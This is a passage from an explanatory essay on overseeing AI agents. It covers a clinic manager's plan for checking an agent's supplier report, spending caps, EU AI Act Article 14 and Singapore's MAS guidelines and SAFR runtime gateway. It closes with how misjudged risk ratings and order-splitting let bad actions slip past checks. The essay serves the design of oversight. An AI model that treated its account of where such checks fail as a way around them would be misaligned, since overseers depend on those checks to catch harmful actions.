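She should instead check the claims that would change her decision if they were false. Suppose the report puts Supplier A at 4.2p a glove, Supplier B at 4.6p and Supplier F at 7p. If A's true price is 10% higher than reported, B is cheaper. F's true price would have to be 40% lower than reported to match A's. She therefore examines A and B closely and checks only the main reason for ruling out each of the others.

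| Minutes | What she does | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Reads the report, recalculates the prices per glove, and compares 500 boxes with the clinic's monthly use | Wrong sums, a missing supplier, too many boxes |
| 12 | Checks that A's gloves are latex-free, including the laboratory report and any recalls | A danger to allergic patients |
| 12 | Checks A's price, box size and minimum order | A false bargain |
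| 8 | Checks B's price and box size | A wrong ranking |
| 16 | Checks why the agent ruled out C, D, E and F | A better supplier rejected by mistake |
| 2 | Compares the order with the report | The wrong product or quantity |

She should do the latex check straight after reading the report. If A fails, she can skip the work on its price and spend the time on B's gloves. If she runs short of time, she should drop F first.

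The spending cap takes none of her hour and stops an order for 5,000 boxes even if she misreads the number, so she doesn't need to look for mistakes that large. She still needs to check the price, since an order at the wrong price can stay under the cap. The plan also depends on the agent holding the order until she finishes.

She will have checked ten of the 40 claims. If a fifth of all the claims are wrong, the other 30 contain about six errors. Most of them probably won't affect this purchase, but she shouldn't send the report to another clinic as "checked", because that clinic might care most about delivery times, which she won't have checked.

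### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The European Commission's *Article 14* summary, which isn't legally binding, adds that oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Oversight can combine built-in safeguards with controls added by the organisation using the system.

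This leaves the choice of layer open for most systems, and the article sets no limit on how many cases one person can oversee. Its effect depends largely on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options from simple checklists to costly studies of whether oversight works. A system could pass a checklist because it has a stop button, even if nobody would notice a problem in time to press it.

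Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. Under the wording reproduced by activeMind.legal, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The word "separately" is important because in the hospital study, the second nurse checked independently in only 1% of the required double checks. Even when two people do check separately, a blurred image could mislead them both.

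The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exemption weakens the rule in settings where a false match could lead to arrest or deportation.

These requirements don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* includes biometrics in this group. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

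Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), ties controls to risk. It issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). Under the guidelines, an institution that can't reduce the risk of an outside AI service to an acceptable level should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service.

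The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) describes basic policies, such as a ban on entering client information, as enough for drafting emails or summarising internal meetings, and stricter controls as necessary for credit decisions and insurance underwriting. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the requirements for oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those for controls over an AI system's life cycle apply from a year later.

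MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents. In the meantime, it has worked with banks and technology companies on a voluntary framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) dates the framework to 3 July 2026 and reports that industry members have applied it to payments and wealth management.

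SAFR works much like the gates described earlier. According to Fintech News Singapore, it checks the agent's identity and authority, the institution's rules and the level of risk before an action runs. It then approves the action, rejects it, sends it to a person, or lets it run but flags it for monitoring. The last option suits reversible actions because it doesn't hold up the work.

Institutions can set up SAFR so that the agent produces a record for checking before each action, or so that a separate gateway intercepts the agent's calls to other systems. The gateway seems safer for irreversible actions because it doesn't depend on the agent to submit each action for checking.

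Guidance for other kinds of agents also reserves human approval for selected actions. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority suggests requiring approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and any boundaries the user has set. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required them to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets a person approve a proposed action or take it over and change the details.

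Some developers also want to relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. This is sensible for frequent, reversible actions, but a good record can be weaker evidence than it seems. After 300 payments without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, and one bad payment could cost more than skipping approvals had saved.

### When someone misjudges the risk

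The main objection to matching checks to risk is that people have to judge the risk first. If they wrongly rate a dangerous task as safe, nobody will look at it closely. For example, a bank could rate email drafting as low-risk and then let the same tool send the emails without reassessing the risk.

Suppose 20 of the clinic group's 1,000 monthly orders are dangerous, and the manager checks the 100 she considers riskiest. Those 100 include 15 of the dangerous orders. She catches 12 of them (80%), so eight of the 20 get through. She never checked five of those eight because she misjudged their risk, so checking the 100 more carefully would not have stopped them.

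Her imperfect ranking is still much better than none. If she checked 100 orders at random, she would on average see two dangerous ones and stop 1.6 of them. Random checking would catch more only if her ranking did worse than chance, which can happen when a fraudster knows the ranking rule and splits a £21,000 purchase into ten orders of £2,100.

She can also look for her own mistakes by sampling the 900 orders she rated as safe. But if she checks 30 a month, she has only about a 16% chance of including at least one of the five dangerous orders. If the pattern continues for a year, the chance rises to about 87%. Sampling therefore corrects a bad rating slowly, perhaps too slowly if a single mistake could injure someone.

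Ratings also go out of date. Pan points out that agents work much faster than people revise the rules that govern them. A senior banker told Pan that whether a bank could update an agent's permissions as events unfold was a difficult question that needed more study. A simpler precaution is to rate an agent again whenever it gets a new tool, a new kind of task or access to new data.

The best protection against a wrong rating is a limit that doesn't depend on the rating. A cap on each supplier's monthly total would stop most of the fraudster's ten orders, even if every one of them looked safe. An agent without an email tool can't email a patient's records to a stranger, even if nobody foresaw that risk. It also can't email the supplier about a late delivery, so someone at the clinic has to do that.
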